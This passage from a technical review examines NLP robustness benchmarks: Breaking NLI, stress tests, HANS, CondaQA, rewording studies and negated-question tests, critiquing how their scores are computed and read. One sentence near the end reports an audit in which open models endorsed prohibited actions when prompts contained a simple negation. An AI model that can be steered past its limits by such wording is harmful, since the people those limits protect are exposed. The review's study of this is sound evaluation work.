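| Always "contradiction" | about 0% | about 98% | about 49% |

KIM still leads, but its margin over ESIM shrinks from 17.9 points to 6.7, and the WordNet baseline drops below ESIM. This average has a bias too. Glockner and colleagues suspected that the networks did well on synonyms only because the two sentences in each pair were almost identical, and such pairs are usually labeled entailment in SNLI. If so, ESIM's 99.7% on synonyms is weak evidence that it has learned that "happy" means "joyful," and the average overstates its ability.

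A single score for Breaking NLI can also hide differences between models, just as the headline score does. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann, 2018) tested InferSent, a network that processes the two sentences separately, and found that it scored 65.6%, the same as ESIM. But on country pairs InferSent scored 77.2% and ESIM 25.4%, while on number pairs InferSent scored 49.4% and ESIM 75.5%.

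### Later models

Within about a year, fine-tuned models had nearly solved the test. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reports scores of 92.2% for the smaller version of BERT, 94.2% for the larger one, and 94.8% for the larger version of MT-DNN, which adds training on the GLUE tasks to BERT. These scores are about level with the human estimate and above the 87.4% that a model would get by always giving the same answer.

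Chien and Kalita thought the most likely reason was BERT's pretraining on a large and varied body of text. That is plausible, because such text contains plenty of evidence that Peru and Mexico are different places. The comparison with the older models is imperfect, though, because the training data differed. Chien and Kalita fine-tuned their models on MultiNLI, while the 65.6% for ESIM comes from training on SNLI. Adding MultiNLI had by itself raised ESIM's score by nine points, but even with that gain ESIM was more than 17 points below the smaller BERT.

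KIM's good result did not carry over to other datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on one NLI dataset and tested them on another. When models trained on SNLI were tested on MultiNLI instead of SNLI, KIM fell from 88.6% to 61.7% and ESIM from 88.0% to 59.2%, while BERT fell only from 90.4% to 75.5%. On SICK, a set of about 10,000 pairs built by a different method, all the models trained on SNLI scored between 53% and 57%. WordNet had fixed little beyond the weakness that Breaking NLI isolates, though that would have been enough for a developer who wanted only to improve on the companion test.

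### Changing the word in both sentences

Breaking NLI changes a word in one sentence, which usually changes the right answer. A perturbation (a controlled edit to a test item) can also leave the right answer unchanged. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) replaces a word that the premise and hypothesis share with the same new word in both. If "girl" becomes "boy" in both sentences, the reasoning that connects them usually stays the same.

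The researchers tried to make the new items as easy as possible, so that strange wording could not explain a failure. They used fill-in-the-blank language models to generate the new words, and kept only those to which the models assigned a higher probability in context than the original word. In a final manual check of 100 variants per dataset, between 91% and 100% were both fluent and faithful to the original reasoning.

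The models' average accuracy on these variants was close to their accuracy on the original items. When a model got the original right, it also got 97% of the variants right. Zgreabăn and colleagues nevertheless concluded from a stricter measure that models generalise poorly. They counted an item as solved only if the model got at least a certain share of its variants right. For most models, this score fell below accuracy on the originals once the required share rose above around 50%.

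That threshold is weak evidence of how often models are inconsistent. Suppose a model gets every variant right for 85% of the items and every variant wrong for 5%, and its success on the remaining 10% is spread evenly between none and all. Its average accuracy is 90%, and its score matches that average at a threshold of 50%. The threshold would still be 50% if only 1% of the items were inconsistent in this way. The drop in scores when nearly all variants must be right is better evidence of inconsistency. This drop was especially steep for the two general language models in the study, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

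### Rewording the questions of current benchmarks

General language models rarely confuse Peru with Mexico, so newer tests of word choice mostly reword questions without changing their meaning. If a model has memorised a benchmark's questions, or relies on particular words in them, its score should fall on the reworded version.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on reworded versions of three benchmarks: MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions; SQuAD, which asks models to find answers in Wikipedia passages; and AMEGA, which asks for free-text answers about clinical cases. The researchers had a Llama model replace words with synonyms. For grammatical changes, a program first identified which transformations a sentence allowed, such as active to passive, and the Llama model then carried one out.

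On MMLU, the synonym changes lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average and the grammatical changes by 1.6. The difference was smaller on SQuAD, where the average losses were 3.4 and 2.7 points on a measure of overlap with the right answer. On AMEGA, which is scored out of 50, the average losses were 1.25 and 0.54 points. Kostić and colleagues concluded that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure.

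They also concluded that leaderboards are unstable, but their figures support this only in part. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models keep their order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the rankings are identical. For the synonym changes, τ was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so if there are no ties, about three pairs changed order on MMLU, nine on SQuAD and 14 on AMEGA. The ranking changed least on MMLU, even though scores fell most there. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 Nano dropped from eighth to twelfth, which matters to anyone choosing between models in the middle of the table.

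Larger models lost more points on MMLU than smaller ones, and Kostić and colleagues took this as a sign that greater size can make a model more fragile. Much of the difference probably arises because models that already score near chance have few points to lose. GPT-OSS-120b dropped 9.7 points from 86.1%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B dropped the same amount from 66.0%. Since guessing gives 25%, the larger model lost about 16% of its advantage over chance and the smaller one about 24%.

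### Whether synonym edits preserve meaning

A fall of 7.7 points is evidence against the models only if the reworded questions still mean the same thing as the originals. One example that Kostić and colleagues printed gives reason to doubt this. The original question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs." The reworded version changes the right answer to "Ladder of necessities."

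The edit replaced "hierarchy of needs," the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities," which is not an established term. The wrong options changed in the same way, with "Expectancy-value," another established term, becoming "Anticipation-benefit." A student who knows the theory could probably still work out the answer, but the question now also tests whether they can recognize renamed terms. The Llama model was instructed to keep domain-specific terms but didn't do so here. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the edits, so it is unclear how many questions have this problem. It may also help explain why synonyms hurt performance so much more on MMLU, which is full of technical terms, than on SQuAD, where the researchers left the answer in the passage unchanged.

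Earlier work on synonym swaps found far worse problems. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four programs that search for word swaps to make BERT misclassify a text. Crowdworkers rated whether single swaps preserved the meaning. Even for the best program, the average rating was above "somewhat agree" for only 24% of swaps shown in context. Ratings for a program that took its synonyms from WordNet fell sharply when the workers saw the surrounding text, because a synonym for one sense of a word is often wrong for another.

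Most of these attacks change several words, and a single invalid swap makes the whole text invalid. If a share *v* of swaps is valid and the swaps are independent, a text with *i* swaps is valid with probability *v*ⁱ. When *v* is 24%, the probability is about 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Using the number of swaps each program made, Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

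Those programs kept whichever swaps fooled the model, which favours bad swaps, so the figure doesn't show how well a language model preserves meaning when asked to. Results also depend on what judges are asked. For *Double Perturbation* (2021), judges labelled the sentiment of texts before and after a single synonym swap. Their label stayed the same for 85% of original texts and for 71% of the texts the researchers had picked as vulnerable. This standard is easier to meet than preserving meaning, because a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its sentiment. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking judges directly whether the meaning is preserved, because people may call two texts "similar" when they differ by only a few important words.

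*Brittlebench* (2026) reports the most reassuring figures. A language model checked 2,400 edited items from six benchmarks and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer. Human judges agreed with the model 94% of the time. Because the model passed almost every item, most of the disagreements were probably over items that people rejected. The real failure rate would then be nearer 6% than 0.2%, which is still low enough for the test to be useful.

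An edit can also make a question harder without changing its answer. "Ladder of necessities" might pass the check in *Brittlebench* because a reader can still find the right option, but people would probably answer wrong more often too. Glockner and colleagues accounted for this by estimating human accuracy on their new pairs. The rewording studies of language models report no comparable figure, so they can't show how much of the models' drop in accuracy people would share.

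Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, avoided one problem by rewording only the questions, not the answer options. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models. Most models still scored lower on the paraphrases, but the rankings stayed close to the originals, with τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. No human checked these paraphrases either, but the stable rankings match Kostić and colleagues' finding on MMLU.

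Lunardi and colleagues suspected that models had memorised some of the original questions, since the drops seemed more common on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. They also found that the same model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across the six wordings. A model's average score can therefore change little even when many of its answers change.

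### Worst-case accuracy

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, expressed this inconsistency as a range around each score. They took 500 problems each from MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). A language model reworded each problem in ways that went well beyond synonyms, such as adding a polite request, setting the problem in a farmer's market or reordering its parts. A second language model discarded versions whose answer had changed, leaving about 20 per problem.

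Worst-case accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the model gets the original and every rewording right. Best-case accuracy counts it as solved if the model gets any of them right. The results on GSM8K include:

| Model | Worst case | Original wording | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2% | 86.2% | 98.2% |
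| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |

The gap between worst and best case averaged 74.7 points across the eight models and three benchmarks. The models are open and have 7 to 34 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

The range looks dramatic partly because of how many attempts each problem gets. If a model has probability *q* of getting each wording right, and its errors are independent, then over *k* wordings:

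worst case = *q*ᵏ

best case = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A model that is 95% accurate on every wording has a worst-case accuracy of 77% with five wordings, 60% with ten and 36% with 20. Some problems in the study had as many as 92 rewordings, which would bring the figure below 1%. The score falls only because the number of tests increases, not because the model is any worse.

Real errors aren't independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on problems that are hard for it. If it always failed on the same 5% of problems, its worst case would be 95% however many times each problem was reworded. A worst-case figure therefore depends on the average accuracy, how much errors cluster and the number of rewordings, but doesn't show how much each contributes. With 20 wordings of each problem, Phi-4's 38.2% would be consistent with any average accuracy from about 41% to 97%.

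Best-case accuracy has the opposite problem. Thakur and colleagues treat a wrong answer that becomes right when the question is reworded as a sign of hidden capability. But on a four-option test with 20 wordings of each question, someone guessing at random each time would get 99.7% of the questions right at least once. The rise of a weak model such as Granite-34B-Code from 46.4% to 89.6% on MMLU is therefore less impressive.

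Thakur and colleagues measured how much the number of rewordings matters. They drew smaller random samples from their own rewordings and counted the problems on which a model's answer went from right to wrong or the reverse. With one rewording, they found 30% of the problems they had found with the full set. With five they found 74%, and with ten 93%. They took the flattening curve as a sign that ten are nearly enough, but the share found has to approach 100% as the sample nears the full set, so the curve can't show how many more problems a larger set would reveal. The paper also gives the average size of the full set as about 20 rewordings in one place and about 13 in another.

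The share of right answers that each type of rewording turns wrong is more informative, because it doesn't grow with the number of rewordings. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of right answers wrong, while adding blank space turned 11.7% wrong. Blank space leaves the words unchanged, so the second figure is a rough baseline, and only the excess over it is much evidence about the effect of wording. The most harmful types were largely the same across the eight models.

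That agreement could mean that the models share a weakness or that some rewordings are faulty. The paper's example of a problem split into smaller questions is about the thickness of four books. The paper prints only part of the new version, and that part gives none of the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct unless the measurements are in the omitted part.

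Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings or the marking, which they call the most important open question about their exact numbers. When they used other language models to write and check the rewordings and mark the answers, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, but the order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed.

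Worst-case figures are therefore most useful for comparing models on one fixed set of rewordings. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3.3-8B are 1.4 points apart on the original GSM8K problems and 12.4 points apart in the worst case. Llama-3.1-8B scores lower than Granite on the original wording but higher in the worst case. Both models in each pair were tested on the same rewordings, so the number of attempts can't explain these changes, although faulty rewordings might affect one model more than another.

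## Tests of negation and sentence structure

Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the right answer, but adding "not" usually does. To handle "not," a model has to detect the word and identify which part of the sentence it applies to. The NLI training data let models skip the second step.

As Linzen described, crowdworkers often made a contradiction by inserting "not," and models learned to answer "contradiction" when the word appeared. Some phrases always went with that label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that, in the data it examined, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction.

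*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 are entailments containing "nobody," "no," "never" or "nothing." A model that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw one of these words would rarely mislabel an entailment as a result. Models trained in the standard way tended to do worst on neutral pairs with these words, which is consistent with their using this shortcut.

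But the shortcut could not produce a high score by itself. Gururangan and colleagues identified the five words most typical of contradictions in MultiNLI, and the most frequent of these appears in only 7.6% of the contradictions.

### The stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by examining the errors of the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, which had the best MultiNLI score of any single model that encodes the two sentences separately. They read 100 errors from each of the matched and mismatched sets, and attributed 29% of those from the matched set to word overlap. The model tended to answer "entailment" when the sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few.

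Negation words accounted for another 13% of the errors. The premise "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles" entails that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended," but the model answered "contradiction." Missing knowledge of the world explained 12% of the errors, and antonyms and numbers about 5% each. The researchers found no cause for 26%.

They then wrote programs to generate large test sets for the causes that a program could reproduce. The tests fall into three classes:

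- **Competence tests** require a particular kind of reasoning. One replaces a word with its antonym, so "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story." The other changes quantities in sentences from algebra problems. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds.
- **Distraction tests** add irrelevant words to a MultiNLI pair without changing the right answer.
- **The noise test** misspells one word of the hypothesis, for example by turning "the" into "teh."

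The distraction tests rely on a rule of logic. A tautology is a statement that is true in every situation, so joining one to a sentence with "and" does not change when that sentence is true. If *p* is the premise, *h* the hypothesis and *T* a tautology, then:

*p* entails *h* exactly when *p* entails (*h* and *T*)

*p* contradicts *h* exactly when *p* contradicts (*h* and *T*)

Naik and colleagues' negation test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set, producing sentences such as "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true." The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the length test adds the same phrase five times to the premise. None of these additions changes the correct label, even for a neutral pair.

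Because these sentences are odd, three people labelled samples from the two tests that use "and true is true." Their labels matched the original ones for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, which is about the usual level of agreement on MultiNLI. Naik and colleagues don't report agreement for the negation test, though its sentences are very similar to those in the word-overlap test.

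Two years later, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, reran the tests on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. All three are pretrained transformers, the type of network that underlies today's language models. The table gives accuracy in percent on the matched genres, where guessing scores 33%. The BiLSTM is a simple baseline network.

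| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
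| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |

The Residual-Stacked-Encoder scored 74.2% on the main set, the highest of the six models in the 2018 study, but only 39.5% on the negation test, the lowest of the six. A developer choosing by the main-set score would have picked the model whose score fell most when the five words were added.

The older models did worse than guessing on antonyms because the two sentences in each pair are almost identical and the models usually answered "entailment." The right answer in this test is always "contradiction," so the answers are even more skewed than in Breaking NLI, and a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The transformers' higher scores are therefore only partial evidence that they know more antonyms.

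### Whether the negation test measures negation

If models take the negation shortcut and treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, adding "false is not true" should make them answer "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues found no increase in these errors. Instead, the models answered "neutral" too often. The researchers suggested that the added words had lowered the overlap between the two sentences, and that this affected the models more than the "not" did.

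The word-overlap test can serve as a control because it adds a similar phrase without a negation. Across the six models of 2018, accuracy fell by an average of 17 points on the word-overlap test and 23 points on the negation test. About three quarters of the fall on the negation test therefore occurs without negation. The rest may not be due to "not" either, because the negation phrase is one word longer and introduces "false." For the three transformers, the average falls were 23 and 30 points, nearly the same proportion.

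Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that transformers are fragile when a distraction contains strong negation words, but the mistakes they report do not fit the shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction. BERT's and XLNet's mistakes were mostly entailed pairs labeled neutral, while RoBERTa's were mostly neutral pairs labeled entailed.

Loss of overlap doesn't fully explain the transformers' drop in accuracy. When Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis once, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points. It rose again when they repeated the phrase, and with five copies it was almost back to normal. If loss of overlap were the only cause, more irrelevant words should have lowered accuracy further. XLNet may have treated a single tautology as part of the claim and discounted a long string of them as noise, but nobody tested this.

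The scores would not drop this way if the model understood the sentences. But the column's "negation" label is misleading, and a developer who took it literally might work on negation and leave most of the problem unsolved.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a test around the wrong answers that particular shortcuts would produce. They called it HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It covers three rules that a model might use to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis:

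- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor."
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced."
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept."

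Each rule is a special case of the one before it. All three work well on MultiNLI, whose training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care." A model could get these 133 right by learning that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

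McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from 30 sentence templates, ten for each rule. The rule gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. Each template produced 1,000 sentence pairs, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in any order, to avoid pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student," which a model could reject because the second sentence is absurd. Where a template depends on the grammar of a particular verb, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training set. HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment," because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear.

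They tested the smaller version of BERT after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%. Averaging the published results for each template gives these accuracies on HANS:

| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | nearly 100% | 16% |

Older models did worse still. ESIM, for example, scored between 0% and 4% on every template where the rule is wrong.

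BERT's scores also varied a lot within each category. It got half the pairs right when the premise had a clause introduced by a word like "if" or "unless," as in "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran." When the hypothesis swapped the two people, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators," it got none right. With passive sentences, BERT answered "entailment" whether the hypothesis named the right or wrong person as the helper.

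A single score for HANS would hide all this. BERT averages about 55% over the whole set, which looks slightly better than guessing, but it was right about 98% of the time on one half and 12% on the other. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) remedies this problem on a different test, with yes-or-no answers, by reporting either a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is right or its accuracy on questions where "no" is right, whichever is lower. By an equivalent measure, BERT's score on HANS would be 12%.

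Because HANS has only two labels, every mistake on a non-entailed pair is an answer of "entailment", which is also what the shortcut predicts. The direction of the errors is therefore weak evidence that BERT relies on the shortcut. Stronger evidence is that BERT gave varied and mostly correct answers on MultiNLI, but answered "entailment" almost every time when the hypothesis reused the premise's words.

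People also find HANS hard. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues dropped 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Nangia and Bowman had measured human accuracy of 92% on MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and the others (77%), so the sentences' difficulty can't explain why BERT failed on only one of the two groups.

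### CondaQA and other negation tests

Template sentences about senators and artists use only a small part of English. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) uses Wikipedia passages instead and covers more than 200 ways of expressing negation, including prefixes ("dishonest"), prepositions ("without") and phrases ("in the absence of").

Crowdworkers edited each passage in three ways, by paraphrasing the negated statement, changing the scope of the negation (the part of the sentence it applies to), and removing the negation. In one passage about the 2020 coronavirus outbreak, selling alcohol and transporting it outside the home were both illegal. The scope edit left sales illegal but made transport legal.

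The worker then wrote questions about what the negated statement implied, and answered each question for the original passage and for all three edits. Changing the scope of the negation changed the answer to 71% of the questions, and removing the negation changed the answer to 78%. The finished set has 14,182 questions with answers.

To measure whether a model follows these changes, Ravichander and colleagues used group consistency, the share of questions that the model answers correctly for every version of the passage. The best model, a question-answering system fine-tuned on CondaQA, got 73% of individual answers right, compared with 91% for people. Its group consistency was 42%, compared with 81% for people.

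The gap between the model and people grows from 18 points to 39, partly because group consistency, like worst-case accuracy, requires several right answers at once. If errors were independent, the model would score 29% and people about 70%.

The edits don't seem to reveal the answers. A BERT model trained to identify the kind of edit from a passage scored 34.4%, about the same as chance. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) uses CondaQA as the main test of a new training method, alongside eight other benchmarks.

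As general language models replaced fine-tuned ones, researchers built larger negation sets and tested bigger models. Hasan and colleagues review several of them. Truong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 and similar models often ignored negation, and that larger models did no better or even worse unless trained to follow instructions. García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) tested models on about 400,000 sentences and found that fine-tuning helped but did not fully solve the problem.

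### Negated questions for recent models

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 105,048 paired prompts. Each pair has a question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and a negated version, "What is not the capital of Spain?" The negation can be "not," "n't," "never" or "by no means."

The questions come from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits test factual knowledge, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds test reasoning about invented or disguised worlds, and GQA and PTR ask about pictures. A program found the part of each question that asks for the answer and inserted the negation there, producing 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked that each negated question was grammatical, clear and a negation of the whole original question. The model rejected 17%, mostly because "never" added an unwanted meaning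 about time.

Yoon and colleagues score a model in three steps. First, they check whether it answers the ordinary question correctly. Second, they calculate the answer-change rate, which is the share of correctly answered questions where the model gives a different answer to the negated version. Third, they check whether each changed answer is of the right kind, such as a city, but they check no other facts about it. GPT-5.6 Luna made all these judgments and agreed with people on 98% of the sampled decisions about whether an answer had changed.

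The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, in percent. Models marked with an asterisk cannot process pictures, so their averages cover only four.

| Model | Ordinary questions right | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B* | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3-7B* | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
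| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in just over half of the cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. When the models changed their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind.

The rates are hard to compare between models because each covers only the questions that the model first got right. These make up about half of the benchmark for the two commercial models and a third for the weakest. A model that correctly answers more questions about obscure facts is therefore tested on a different set of negated questions.

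### Why the original answer persists

Yoon and colleagues found that the six open models repeated answers they were meant to avoid more often when they had been more confident in them, though the strength of this pattern varied. One might have expected greater confidence to make an answer easier to avoid.

To find out why, the researchers looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. A language model processes a prompt in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one word to another, and others, called neurons, adjust the result. When the word "not" appears in the question about Spain, three things change:

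- Heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain" now attend to it less.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of," which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
- Some neurons raise the score of a favourite city, such as "Paris."

The model reduces support for "Madrid" and increases support for a substitute, then outputs whichever has more. It does this instead of first computing that the answer is Madrid and then excluding it. If the original answer started with strong support, the model may still output it.

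The substitute can also cause a failure. Each model tends to favour the same few answers to negated questions, whatever the original answer was. If the favourite is the original answer, the model promotes the word it should avoid. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when its favourite differed from the original answer and in 34% when the two were the same.

Measurements in Gemma 3-12B support part of this account. In one important attention head, the correction was present but weaker when the model failed. The share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it wrongly repeated the answer.

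Yoon and colleagues also took 606 pairs where the model had repeated its answer and artificially strengthened the components behind the correction. The model still repeated its answer in 58% of them. Strengthening randomly chosen components had far less effect, so the components behind the correction do influence the result. But the account is incomplete, because more than half of the failures remained.

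The reason the correction falls short is less certain. If the model repeats the original answer because it retrieves that answer more strongly, the retrieving heads should contribute more to it in the failures than in the successes. Yoon and colleagues did not find this in any of the four models, and in the smallest, the heads contributed less. The link between confidence and repetition is therefore only a correlation. The researchers could not examine the internals of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, which may work differently.

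### What a negated question measures

The account describes a model that answers immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first could note that the capital is Madrid and then choose another city, the procedure Yoon and colleagues found missing. Commercial models often have a mode for this, but the paper does not state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 used it. The rates of 48.0% and 60.3% may therefore understate what these models can do when they reason first.

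There is also no human baseline. Three of the researchers checked samples of the questions and of the scoring, but nobody recorded how people answer the negated questions. Most people who noticed the "not" would probably name another city, but some would miss it. HANS and CondaQA both have human scores, and ordinary readers got about a quarter of the HANS items wrong.

A more basic problem is that hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any answer is correct, and none is useful. Someone who received this question in a message might well assume that the "not" was a typo and reply "Madrid." A model trained to be helpful could do the same, and the more certain it was of the ordinary answer, the more natural that guess would be. The link between confidence and repetition fits this explanation as well as it fits a weak correction.

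The design doesn't separate the two. When GPT-5.6 Luna checked the questions, it was told to judge grammar and not to reject a question for being unusual. It passed every question in the final set as having a clear negation, then repeated its original answer to about half of those it could answer. It could evidently recognise the negation when told to look for it. A better test would use prompts that give a reason for asking the negated question. For example, someone writing a quiz needs wrong options, and a model that offered "Madrid" as a wrong option for Spain's capital would clearly be wrong.

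The answer-change rate is also easy to raise without improving how a model handles negation. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on negated PopQA questions in several ways. One standard method raised the rate on new PopQA questions from 58% to 100%, but only 43% of the new answers were of the right kind. Another reached 97%, always with answers of the right kind, but within each type of question the model gave the same answer about 92% of the time. The researchers' own method gave varied answers of the right kind and reached 97% on PopQA and 85% on the other five benchmarks. A leaderboard that showed only the answer-change rate would have ranked this method below the one whose answers were mostly of the wrong kind.

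Hasan and colleagues show how much the wording of a negation can affect models' accuracy. They asked 29 models whether one statement about probability follows from another, for example whether someone who "must be at the party" will probably be there. The models were right 52% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that," but 34% of the time when it began with the logically equivalent "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that."

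English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and someone who hears it that way will answer "yes" if the statement is true. This reading would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79% on the first wording and 18% on the second, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The model seems to have consistently answered a different question rather than failed to understand negation. But this reading doesn't explain why the models did about as well on "Is it not probable that...?", which can also invite agreement, as on "Is it incorrect that...?" Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so their results also describe immediate answers.

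"What is not the capital of Spain?" can't be read as an invitation to agree, so this ambiguity doesn't explain Yoon and colleagues' results. But in both studies, the score depends partly on how a model interprets the speaker's meaning. That is less of a concern when the negation is an instruction with consequences. In a 2026 audit of models' ethical decisions, cited by Hasan and colleagues, Elkins and Chun found that open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

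## Tests of how much data a model needs

The tests of word meaning and negation score a finished model's answers but do not measure how much training data it needed. Suppose two models reach 90% on a task, one after 1,000 examples and the other after 100,000. A leaderboard would rank them equally, but a developer with only 2,000 examples could use only the first. Breaking NLI found some evidence of slow learning in ESIM, which usually recognised two words as mutually exclusive only if its training data contained contradictions with that pair.

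Data efficiency is how much a model learns from a given amount of data. That data can be pretraining data, which is the general text a model is trained on before it is applied to the task, or task examples, which are the labelled items a developer uses for fine-tuning or puts in the prompt. The amount of computation is separate because it also depends on the model's size and how many times the model is trained on the same text. Reducing one of these three often means increasing another. For example, BERT needs fewer labelled sentence pairs than an untrained network of the same design, but only because it was pretrained on so much general text.

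### Learning curves, data budgets and few-shot scores

A learning curve plots a model's score against the number of examples it has trained on. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues drew such curves for BERT and ELMo, a slightly older pretrained network, on MultiNLI and the question-answering benchmark SQuAD. They were surprised that both models needed about 40,000 examples to get close to their final performance, despite so much pretraining. A network with BERT's design but no pretraining reached only 66.3% on MultiNLI with the whole training set.

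Learning curves are hard to turn into a ranking because they can cross. Yogatama and colleagues imagine one model that reaches 90% after a hundred examples and then stops improving, and another that needs a million examples to reach 90% but levels off at 92%. They consider the first model the better learner, although anyone with a million examples would choose the second.

A test with a fixed data budget gives every model the same amount of data and compares the results. This produces a simple ranking, but only for that budget. A few-shot score limits the number of task examples to a handful but usually doesn't limit the pretraining data. It is therefore a poor measure of overall data efficiency, since a model that needs only three examples of a task may have been trained on thousands of similar ones from the web.

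### Online code length

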